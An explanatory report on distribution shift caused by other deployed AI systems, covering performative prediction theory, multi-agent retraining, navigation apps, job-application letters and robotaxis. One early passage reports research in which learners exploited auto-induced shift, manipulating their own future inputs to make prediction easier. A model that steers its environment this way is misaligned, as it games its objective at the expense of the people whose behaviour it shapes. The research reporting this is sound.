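# Distribution Shift Caused by Other Deployed AI Systems

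## How one deployed AI system changes the data another system meets

An AI system can become less accurate when another developer deploys a different AI system on the same roads or websites, or in the same markets. The new system changes what happens there, while the first keeps applying patterns that no longer hold. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Most accounts of distribution shift attribute it to the outside world or to the system itself, rather than to other AI systems.

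Training data are the recorded examples from which a developer fits a model, such as past loan applications together with a note of who repaid. Deployment means putting the finished model to work on new cases. The developer has to assume that the new cases resemble the old ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, writes the training distribution as $p_S(x, y)$ and the distribution in use as $p_T(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the outcome. If the two may differ in any way at all, no method can learn a reliable classifier. So researchers study restricted kinds of difference, chiefly these:

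- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to label cartoons.
- Label shift: the outcomes change in frequency. A disease becomes more common, though its symptoms stay as they were.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome changes. Clothes that counted as fashionable last year no longer do.

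Concept shift can be hard to detect because the inputs may not change. In the textbook's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same, so a developer who monitored only the pictures would miss the change.

### Where a shift comes from

Some distribution shifts would happen even if no AI system existed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. They contrast this with auto-induced distributional shift, called self-induced shift here, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes its inputs. For example, an effective collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. In the textbook's example, a lender finds that applicants who wear Oxfords repay more often than those who wear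 sneakers, and starts basing loans on footwear. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, so footwear no longer predicts repayment.

Krueger and colleagues worried that a learner might exploit such effects. In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next round and therefore easier to predict. Models did not exploit this under ordinary gradient training, but often did once the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst of several models with copies of the best. Rotating the models through different copies of the environment removed the problem in this test, though it worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

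A whole field, performative prediction, now studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Its central object is the distribution map, a function that says what data result when a given model is deployed. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, sort shifts into external ones, such as an ageing population of hospital patients, and internal ones that follow from a model's own deployment. Another developer's system fits neither box well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two boxes in one formula:

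$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

The data at time $t$ are a mixture of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which responds to the developer's own model $\theta$, and $P_t$, which changes for outside reasons. The weight $\alpha_t$ sets how much each part counts. A rival's deployment would have to go into $P_t$, alongside the seasons and government policy. This works as long as the rival system does not respond to the developer's model, because $P_t$ by definition does not depend on $\theta$. A rival that retrains on data the first model has altered breaks this assumption.

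*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same criticism more broadly, arguing that the actions and adaptations of other agents are a key source of distribution shift, and that methods built for a single agent ignore them or at best treat them as an outside force. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) instead models the data as depending on every deployed model at once.

Shift from other systems is harder for a developer to handle than shift caused by its own model. A developer knows when it releases its own model. It can try the model on a small share of users, compare them with the rest, and withdraw the model if the data change for the worse. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a developer who knows the distribution map in enough detail can even simulate the world's response and retrain inside the simulation.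 A developer affected by somebody else's product has none of these advantages. It usually has no access to the other model, cannot run the experiment, and may learn of the release from its own rising error rate.

### Four routes from one system to another

A deployed AI system most directly changes the data another system receives when the two meet. If one company trains its cars on recordings of human traffic and a second company puts its own cars on the same streets, the first company's cars have to predict vehicles that hardly occur in the recordings. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) gives this as the background to a video in which driverless taxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla face one another and none gets through. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. The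 Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla reversed and advanced several times.

Herger may be right, but we can't tell from the clip. 凤凰网 instead blames the lack of any way for cars from different companies to agree on who goes first. Three systems trained on plenty of robotaxi traffic could still deadlock for that reason, and there would then be little or no distribution shift.

A deployed system can also change another system's data by changing what people do. The other system learned from their old behaviour but now receives the new behaviour as input. The best-measured case comes from hiring. On April 19, 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com launched, without announcing it beforehand, a tool that writes cover letters tailored to a job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than five million applications from before and after the launch. Before it, a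 letter that closely matched the post was a fair sign that the employer would get in touch. Afterwards, the correlation between matching and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories.

The tool had written only 16.8% of the letters, yet the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Employers could not tell the two apart, so they discounted both. These employers were people, and nobody measured an AI system failing. But a screening model trained on the earlier records to predict callbacks from letters would have relied on a relation that was now about half as strong, which is concept shift. Filtering out the machine-written letters would not have restored the old relation. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, may have caused some of the change.

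Speech has changed too, though less durably. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used unscripted podcast conversations to estimate how often speakers would have used certain words if ChatGPT had never been released. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve", a favourite word of early ChatGPT, was about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, but later fell below it. The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms. Participants then described new pictures without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

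*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) draws more cautious conclusions about everyday speech. It reports a moderate rise in AI-associated words but no significant rise for "delve", and acknowledges that chatbots may have amplified words that were already spreading. The experiment is strong evidence of some influence, but it is less clear how much of the change in everyday speech that influence explains. Neither study tested whether a speech recogniser or any other system got worse.

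The third route is slower and runs through records. A deployed system leaves traces, such as text on a web page or clicks in a log, and another developer collects them along with human traces, often unmarked, and trains on the mixture. Search clicks give an idea of the size of the effect. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 people in the United States in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where an AI summary appeared and in 15% of visits without one. These figures compare different searches, and Pew reconstructed who had seen a summary by running the queries again, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the summaries. But a model trained to treat a click as a sign of a useful page would learn from a log in which many satisfied readers never clicked.

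When a deployed AI system changes the records used to train a new model, the training data shift. The people the new model serves may stay the same while its training data describe them less well than older data did. When generative models are trained on model output over successive generations, the extreme result is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

Finally, prices, rules and infrastructure can change in response to AI systems, which affects everyone who depends on them. Fybish and Susnjak mention stock forecasts that influence trades and so move the price, which is an input to every other trader's model. The web's rules on automated copying have changed especially quickly. A site can use a file named robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) it wants to keep out. In the collections of web text that *terms.txt* discusses, almost none of the text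 was restricted for AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, more than 5% of it was, as was over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. By August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

A later developer who respects these files gets a different sample of the web, with less from the most visited sites, regardless of its own conduct. Restrictions aimed at AI developers also harm others. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, reports that major news outlets now block this archive of old web pages to keep AI developers from using their articles. The Internet Archive warns of gaps in the public record, and the same gaps will appear in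 the training data of any model that learns from archived news.

### The navigation example

Navigation apps can affect each other's data in several of these ways at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a single app when a concert ends and an accident has half blocked the main road. Suppose there are two apps instead. Each has learned from past traffic how long each road takes, and each forecasts that a country lane will be quicker, so both apps' users avoid the main road. The lane could have carried either app's users alone, but not both groups, so it jams, the main road clears, and both forecasts turn out wrong. Each app's developer finds an error that its own users only partly explain, and both apps will next learn from logs that include that evening's traffic.

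Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average. When few drivers followed the apps, traffic spread over slightly more roads than it did without them. This effect reversed somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption, and at full adoption drivers used 4% to 14% fewer road segments, depending on the city and the service. Mixing several services gave similar results, so competition between apps did not by itself spread drivers out. The simulation measured roads used and emissions, but not how wrong the forecasts became. It also used typical traffic rather than live conditions, so it did not capture how apps react to one another.

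The loop can settle in the model from *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), where app users leave a crowded freeway for smaller roads until all routes take equally long. This happens once about 17% of motorists use an app. No driver can then gain by switching, and a forecast of equal times would be correct. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes a worse outcome, in which drivers' responses to live recommendations leave part of the traffic stuck at the entrance to the network. Whether the apps settle or keep reacting to one another depends on how strongly drivers react and how the apps retrain. The equations for this belong with the theory of several models retraining together.

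### Hard cases at the boundary

A usable test is whether the affected system's data would have been different had the other AI system never been deployed. The test ignores motive, so deliberate attacks can count. When spammers rewrite their messages by hand to get past a filter, they are reacting to the filter, so the shift is self-induced. If they use a language model to write messages they could not otherwise have produced, another AI system has helped cause the shift, which brings it within the scope of this report. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise treat adversarial attacks as a kind of performative prediction. Deliberate attacks still need different remedies, because an attacker will try to work around any fix and will give no warning.

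Competition may or may not change the mix of data a system receives. A rival that takes a random tenth of its customers does commercial harm but leaves the mix unchanged. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where the mix does change. Several banks have their own loan models, and when one tightens its threshold, the applicants it rejects go to the others, which then face a different mix of borrowers. This counts as shift from another AI system only if a model set the threshold. A committee of loan officers could change the data just as much, but that would be an ordinary outside event. *Competing AI* (2020) studies such a process over time in a model where users choose between rival predictors and each predictor learns from the users it wins. Each predictor comes to specialise in one group, often making worse predictions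 for the population as a whole.

A rival's update does not cause distribution shift if it leaves the data another system receives unchanged, however much it improves the rival's product. That system is as accurate as it was before and only looks worse by comparison.

A model deliberately trained on a rival's outputs may well suffer from distribution shift, since the rival's answers differ from what real users write. Its developers are responsible for that shift because they chose the data, knew where it came from and can stop using it. The case is different if they send live requests to the rival's model and feed the replies into their own system, because an update to the rival's model then changes their inputs overnight. This is a direct encounter between deployed systems, like the one on the street in Austin.

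## What happens when several models retrain on data they all influence

When drivers' reactions make a navigation app's forecasts wrong, its developer will usually retrain the model on recent data and deploy the new version. This works well as long as the data don't depend on the model. But when several developers retrain at once, each new model changes the data the others will train on next. The models may then settle, swing more and more widely, or keep changing without ever repeating. Researchers have found conditions for each outcome, mostly in systems far simpler than real ones.

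The theory began with a single developer. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They assumed that the map itself never changes, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. A new competitor breaks this assumption. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, restored it by making the data depend on every deployed model:

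$$z_i \sim \mathcal{D}_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$$

Here $z_i$ is a data point that developer $i$ receives, and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ are the models of all $n$ developers. In the navigation case, every developer observes the same travel times, so the maps $\mathcal{D}_i$ are identical. In university admissions, the maps differ because each university has its own applicants, but those applicants write their applications with several universities' rules in mind.

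A set of models is performatively stable if each one is already the best fit to the data that all of them produce together:

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[\ell_i(z_i;\theta_i^*)\big] \le \mathbb{E}^*\big[\ell_i(z_i;\theta)\big] \quad \text{for every developer } i \text{ and every model } \theta$$

The loss $\ell_i$ measures how badly a model predicts a data point, and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the data that the starred models produce. Those data stay fixed while developer $i$ looks for the model that fits them best, as in an ordinary training run. If the models are stable, every developer can retrain and get back the model it already had.

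### Two apps settle and three do not

Suppose that a trip along a main road takes, on average,

$$z = 60 - 0.4\,(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_n)$$

minutes, where $\theta_i$ is app $i$'s forecast for that road. The numbers are invented, but the minus sign is realistic, since a longer forecast sends drivers elsewhere and shortens the trip for those who remain. After each round, every developer observes the average travel time and makes it the new forecast. All the apps start at 30 minutes.

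| Round | Forecast with two apps | Forecast with three apps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 20.5 |

With two apps, the forecasts overshoot by less each round and settle at 33.3 minutes. Three apps also have a stable forecast, 27.3 minutes, but they stay there only if they start exactly there. From any other starting point, they move away from it, and the gap grows by a fifth each round. By the thirteenth round the forecast is negative, so the formula no longer applies to a real road. If we don't let travel times fall below zero, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 60 minutes.

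If the third app arrives after the first two have settled at 33.3 minutes, and it also forecasts 33.3, the trip immediately drops to 20 minutes. The new app has shifted the data for the two older ones, whose forecasts are now wrong by 13 minutes although neither app has changed. Retraining makes the errors larger, with forecasts of 20, 36 and 16.8 minutes in the next three rounds. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong as soon as it is in use, so a developer who checked only their own model's training error would miss the problem.

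### Why a stable model is not a Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing its own model while the others keep theirs, taking into account how the new model would change the data. Models are performatively stable when no developer could fit the present data better with a different model, ignoring how that model would change the data.

Narang and colleagues distinguish stability from a Nash equilibrium by splitting the slope of developer $i$'s expected loss into two parts, $P_i + Q_i$. $P_i$ is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, and $Q_i$ is the effect of the data changing in response. Except for models at the edge of the permitted range, stability requires $P_i = 0$, while a Nash equilibrium requires $P_i + Q_i = 0$.

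In the navigation example, the stable model is also the model with the lowest error on the data it produces. A forecast equal to the average travel time has no systematic error to remove, so the developer gains nothing by shifting the traffic. The two models differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, which has one developer and a yes-or-no outcome. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model predicts "yes" with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. The stable model is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, whereas the model with the lowest error on the data it produces is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

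With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable model predicts a 64.3% chance of "yes" when $X = 1$, and "yes" occurs 64.3% of the time. The lowest-error model predicts 75%, but "yes" occurs only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller (0.225 against 0.230) because its exaggerated predictions push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. It isn't obviously a defect that a stable model ignores its own influence, because a developer who took that influence into account might use it to make people more predictable.

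Developers who only retrain are not looking for a Nash equilibrium. To find one, they would need to know how the data respond to their own models, and Narang and colleagues can guarantee success only under conditions they call quite restrictive.

### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Narang and colleagues predicts when repeated retraining will settle. It uses three quantities:

- $\alpha$ is how sharply the losses curve around their best fit. A large $\alpha$ means that a small change in the data can move the best fit only a little.
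- $\beta_i$ is how strongly a change in a data point changes the slope of developer $i$'s loss.
- $\gamma_i$ is how far developer $i$'s data move when the deployed models move. The distance between two distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

These combine into a single number:

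$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\rho$.

The proof starts with two sets of deployed models a distance $r$ apart. The data they produce for developer $i$ differ by at most $\gamma_i r$, so the slopes of that developer's loss differ by at most $\beta_i\gamma_i r$. Over all developers together, the slopes differ by at most $r\sqrt{\sum_i \beta_i^2\gamma_i^2}$. Because the losses curve with strength at least $\alpha$, the best fits differ by at most that amount divided by $\alpha$, which is $\rho r$. When $\rho < 1$, retraining is therefore a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two sets of models to at most $\rho$ times its previous value. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining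 then converges to the same point from every start.

For the navigation apps, take the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_i - z)^2$. Its slope is $\theta_i - z$, which gives $\alpha = \beta_i = 1$. The average travel time moves by 0.4 times the sum of the changes in the forecasts, and this is at most $0.4\sqrt{n}$ times the distance between the old and new sets of forecasts. So $\gamma_i = 0.4\sqrt{n}$, and

$$\rho = \sqrt{n \cdot (0.4\sqrt{n})^2} = 0.4\,n$$

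This is 0.8 for two apps and 1.2 for three, the same factors by which the gap shrinks and grows in the table. The two apps need 16 rounds to come within a tenth of a minute of the stable forecast, which is slow if each round requires a month of data collection.

The theorem guarantees convergence when $\rho$ is below 1, but retraining can still converge when $\rho$ is above 1. The apps in the example are a worst case because they all learn from the same number and always move in the same direction. If the travel time were instead $60 - \theta_1 + \theta_2$, $\rho$ would be 2, but the two influences would cancel and both apps would reach 60 minutes after one round.

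A new app raises $\rho$ only if it increases the share of traffic that follows forecasts of any kind. The third app did so by bringing new influence, for instance by persuading drivers who had never used an app. If it had only taken users from the other two, the total influence of 0.8 would have been split three ways, $\rho$ would have stayed at 0.8, and the forecasts would still have settled.

In practice, developers fit their models to samples rather than exact averages. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* covers this case under the same kind of condition, with $\rho$ below 1. The random error in each retrained model is approximately normal in large samples, so a developer can put a confidence interval around the model's parameters. But the error in any round includes error carried over from earlier rounds.

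### Chaos when collective influence is large

The apps above jump all the way to the newest average. Many learning systems take smaller steps, and caution of this kind helps, but only up to a point. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu, in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied $n$ developers who all predict the same outcome $y$ from several features $x$:

$$y = \Big\langle \theta^0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\theta^i,\ x \Big\rangle + \text{noise}$$

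The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The vector $\theta^0$ holds the weights that would apply if nobody had deployed a model, and $\lambda_i$ is the influence of developer $i$. In the paper's example, the developers are hedge funds predicting a price, and $\lambda_i$ stands for a fund's capital. The sum $L_n = \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n$ is the collective influence. As in the road example, the influence is negative, so the more weight the models give a feature, the less that feature raises the outcome.

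Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to one. In every round, each developer multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss for that weight, and then rescales the weights so they add up to one again. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given group of developers and under some technical conditions, the models converge to the stable point if all the learning rates are small enough. They also prove, for two features and a learning rate common to all developers, that for any given learning rate, however small, there is a level of collective influence beyond which the system becomes chaotic. It makes no difference whether the influence comes from one large fund or many small ones.

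Chaos here is meant in the sense defined by the mathematicians Li and Yorke. The system has uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. It also has cycles of every possible length. The definition allows these starting points to be rare, so the theorem alone doesn't establish whether a typical group of developers would experience chaos, and we have to look at the simulation to find out.

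If all developers start with the same model, they keep the same model forever, and with two features a single number $p$, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole system. With the values chosen for the simulation, it changes according to

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{a(p_t - 0.7)}}, \qquad a = 20\,\eta\,(1+L_n)$$

The stable point is 0.7. Differentiating the formula shows that each round multiplies a small deviation from 0.7 by $1 - 0.21a$, so the deviation dies out only if $a$ is below about 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an influence of 1 per fund, eight funds can settle at 0.7, but a ninth makes that point unstable. At a collective influence of 14, Piliouras and Yu found chaotic movement in both the weights and the prediction error, which persisted when the developers estimated their slopes from small noisy samples.

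By the same calculation, fourteen funds could settle if they all cut their learning rate to about 0.03. But the largest safe rate is inversely proportional to $1 + L_n$, so any fixed rate becomes unsafe once enough funds enter. No single fund can work out the safe rate from its own model, because that rate depends on the other funds' capital.

### Finding stable models beyond the threshold

The three navigation apps have a stable forecast that ordinary retraining never reaches, but anyone who knows the formula can find it by solving $\theta = 60 - 1.2\,\theta$, which gives 27.3. This example doesn't show that a cleverer procedure could find such points in general.

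In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied a single developer whose model has many parameters. They proved that computing an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once $\rho$ exceeds 1, even by a small margin that depends on the accuracy required, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing it. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model, provided that each parameter has to stay within fixed limits.

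Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes. If a developer can learn about the world only by proposing a model and observing what retraining would turn it into, the number of proposals it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A developer could instead force $\rho$ below 1 by adding a penalty that keeps the parameters small, but this may remove the stable models worth finding.

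The result also applies to several developers. In the hard cases with squared error, the loss is a sum with one term per parameter, so we can assign each parameter to a different developer without changing which points are stable. Many developers who each forecast one number and influence one another unevenly can therefore face the same hard problem. The navigation apps in our example avoid it because they are all alike.

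Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by requiring something weaker than a single stable model. They allow a mixture, in which the developer draws one of several models at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their method uses regret, the gap between a learner's total loss over $T$ rounds and that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

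$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ in round $t$, and the maximum is reached at the best fixed model.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round, $\text{Regret}_T/T$, shrinks towards zero whatever data it receives. Common forms of gradient descent are no-regret. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs such an algorithm and then draws uniformly from all the models it deployed, the mixture is stable up to an error of $\text{Regret}_T/T$. They assume nothing about how people respond to the predictions.

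The short proof compares the mixture with the best single alternative on the same data. The mixture's average loss is the average over past rounds, and the best alternative is the best fixed model in hindsight, so the difference between their losses is the average regret, apart from sampling noise that averages out to zero. The theorem is so general because the definition of a stable mixture requires little more than the algorithm already provides.

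The same proof works for any number of developers, as long as each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, and it needs no condition like $\rho < 1$. The stable object is a mixture over whole rounds, in which every developer uses its model from the same randomly chosen round. If rival companies each drew independently from their own past models, they would create combinations that never occurred, and the theorem does not cover those. For competitors who don't coordinate, the result is better read as a statement about the past, that no developer would have done better on average over the whole run with one fixed model.

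One no-regret method is very familiar. If the loss curves strongly enough, a developer can simply retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. When the three navigation apps do this, again starting at 30, their forecasts go to 24, 27.6, 27.36 and 27.31, and they settle at the stable 27.3 that they previously fled. Old data act as a brake here. (They can also be out of date, which is one of the trade-offs in deciding when and how to retrain.)

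Deploying a long series of models costs money. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a procedure for a single developer that needs roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The earlier method needed a number that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. When high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case. They also show that if $\rho$ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get one model that is stable by itself. A mixture is therefore needed only where single stable models are hard to find or do not exist.

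### A stable outcome can still be a bad one

Developers can reach a stable point, where they have no reason to retrain, and still predict badly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No single forecast is stable, and ordinary retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, each wrong by the maximum amount. A developer who retrains on all past data ends up with a stable mixture of forecasts close to one half. The squared error is then about a quarter, the same as from forecasting one half for a fair coin toss. No model could do better in this example, but in other cases retraining leads away from a better model. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases in which the stable solution has the highest error of all the available models.

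For a single developer, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the best one, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence on the data, $L_z$ is how fast the loss can change with the data, and $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss. This offers some reassurance when influence is weak, but the guarantee weakens as influence grows. Narang and colleagues left open how stable points compare with the best outcome for everyone when there are several developers. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model of systems that learn from people those systems have influenced, in which some of the points where learning settles are also worse than others.

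Even accurate and stable predictions can do harm, because the loss function counts only prediction errors. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges more to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 4% of a group would default at ordinary interest rates, that each member borrows from several lenders, and that the default rate is 4% plus 0.3 times the sum of the lenders' risk estimates. With two lenders, retraining settles at an estimate of 10%. With three, it settles at 40%, and nine in ten of the defaults would not have happened at ordinary interest rates. In both cases $\rho$ is below 1 and the estimates match the observed default rate exactly, so every lender would pass an accuracy check.

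These figures are also invented, but they show why a stable outcome isn't necessarily fair or safe. Judging whether a group of models does damage requires knowing what would have happened without them, and data collected while they are running may not be enough to determine that.

### Assumptions that real systems break

The convergence theorems require that a small change in a model cause only a small change in the data. Cut-offs violate this condition. If a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk, a slight change in a patient's prediction can determine whether they are treated, and so change their prospects. Farina and Perdomo report that public schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and that actual graduation rates jump at that threshold. In their paper on deployments, they call the restrictions on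 model influence "patently false in practice". That is fair for cut-offs, but the restrictions may be more realistic where many people respond gradually, as drivers might to a slightly longer travel-time forecast.

The theorems also require losses that curve strongly in every direction, which neural networks do not have. Even the two most common losses for simple models, squared error and log loss, lack the required curvature at individual data points unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong curvature, retraining can cycle forever, no matter how weak the influence on the data is. For losses without such a simple shape, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe results that aim only for a model at which the slope of the loss is small. The no-regret results do not need strong curvature, but their algorithms still rely on losses without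 separate valleys, which deep networks do not have.

The basic theory also assumes that data respond immediately to new models, that they don't depend on earlier models, and that all developers retrain at the same time. A bank's customers, however, may take years to change their finances before they apply again, and music listeners respond to everything a service has ever recommended to them, not only to its latest model's recommendations. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, but their guarantee again holds only on average over the past. Real developers also retrain at different times and on overlapping stretches of data, which can make the system either more or less stable.

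The models also assume a fixed list of developers with fixed influence, whereas companies enter, leave and grow. As the third navigation app showed, the guarantee for the old group doesn't cover the new one. Narang and colleagues also assume that each developer knows the others' parameters, arguing that people could not respond to the models if the parameters were secret. But a driver can respond to a forecast without knowing anything about the model behind it, and that response can change a rival's data. Ordinary retraining doesn't require knowing the others' parameters, since each developer uses only its own data, but calculating $\rho$ in advance does.

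No one seems to have measured $\rho$ for a real group of competing AI systems. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, most experiments in the field take an existing dataset and add an artificial rule for how people react, because a company that has deployed one model can observe only the response to that model. So although we know that an extra entrant can destabilise systems that worked before, and roughly what this depends on, we don't know how close any actual road network or market is to the threshold.

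## Self-driving vehicles that share the road with other automated vehicles

A self-driving car learns from traffic records how other vehicles usually move. If some of those vehicles become automated, or if people start to drive differently around automated vehicles, the car may predict movements that no longer happen. Researchers have recorded in detail how drivers behave when they meet automated cars on real roads.

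Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, describe two main designs. A modular driving system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, while an end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn sensor data into steering and braking. In a modular system, the prediction part takes a map and the recent positions of nearby vehicles, and returns several movements that each vehicle might make, with a probability for each. It learns to do this from recorded scenes, by seeing the first few seconds and predicting the rest. The planning part then picks the plan $a$ with the lowest expected cost,

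$$\sum_k p_k\,c(a,k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the other vehicle makes movement $k$, and $c(a,k)$ is the resulting delay or danger. An end-to-end network may have no separate forecast, but its choices still depend on how other vehicles behaved during training.

Suppose one company's car is about to merge between a Waymo and the person driving behind it. The merging car's forecast can be wrong about the Waymo, which may slow down where a person would not, and about the person, who may follow a Waymo more closely than they would follow another driver.

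### Following distances behind automated cars

The usual measure of following distance is time headway, the time between the front car passing a point and the next car reaching it. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared headways in 274 cases of a person following a Waymo and 1,032 cases of a person following another person, using recordings from the Waymo cars' own sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. It found no significant difference, but people left less space behind a Waymo when traffic came to a standstill.

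People also got into riskier positions behind Waymos. In nearly 10% of the readings, the cars would have collided within two seconds if both had kept their speed, a larger share than behind human drivers. Under a stricter criterion, which also required that the follower would have to brake hard, the shares were only 0.28% behind Waymos and 0.19% behind human drivers. The overall differences were statistically significant, but the sensors took ten readings a second, so a few close approaches could account for many of the risky readings.

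Waymo's own cars differed more clearly from human drivers. Hu and colleagues' fitted curves imply a median headway of about 3.5 seconds for a Waymo and 2.7 seconds for a human driver. Another company's car trained only on human drivers would therefore underestimate a Waymo's typical headway by nearly a quarter.

The ride-hailing company Lyft released similar recordings from 20 automated Ford Fusions in Palo Alto, California. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reports that an earlier analysis found people kept shorter and less variable headways behind Lyft's cars than behind human drivers. Many researchers concluded that people change their behaviour when they follow an automated car.

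*Beyond behavioural change*, a study from Delft University of Technology, objects that the two situations differ in other ways. The recordings may have caught drivers at different stages of following, such as catching up with the car in front rather than cruising behind it. Automated cars also vary their speed less and have their own driving style. The researchers split the Lyft data into comparable groups, ran simulations, and found that all three differences contributed to the shorter headways.

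The explanation matters for forecasting traffic. If the recordings merely caught drivers at different stages, the traffic may not have changed. If people follow closely because the car in front drives smoothly, the traffic has changed, but this is covariate shift, because drivers respond to a smooth leader as they always did and now encounter more of them. A forecasting model that takes the front car's recent speed into account could still be accurate. If people followed an automated car more closely than a human driver who moved in exactly the same way, that would be concept shift, and a model could not learn it from records made before automated cars arrived.

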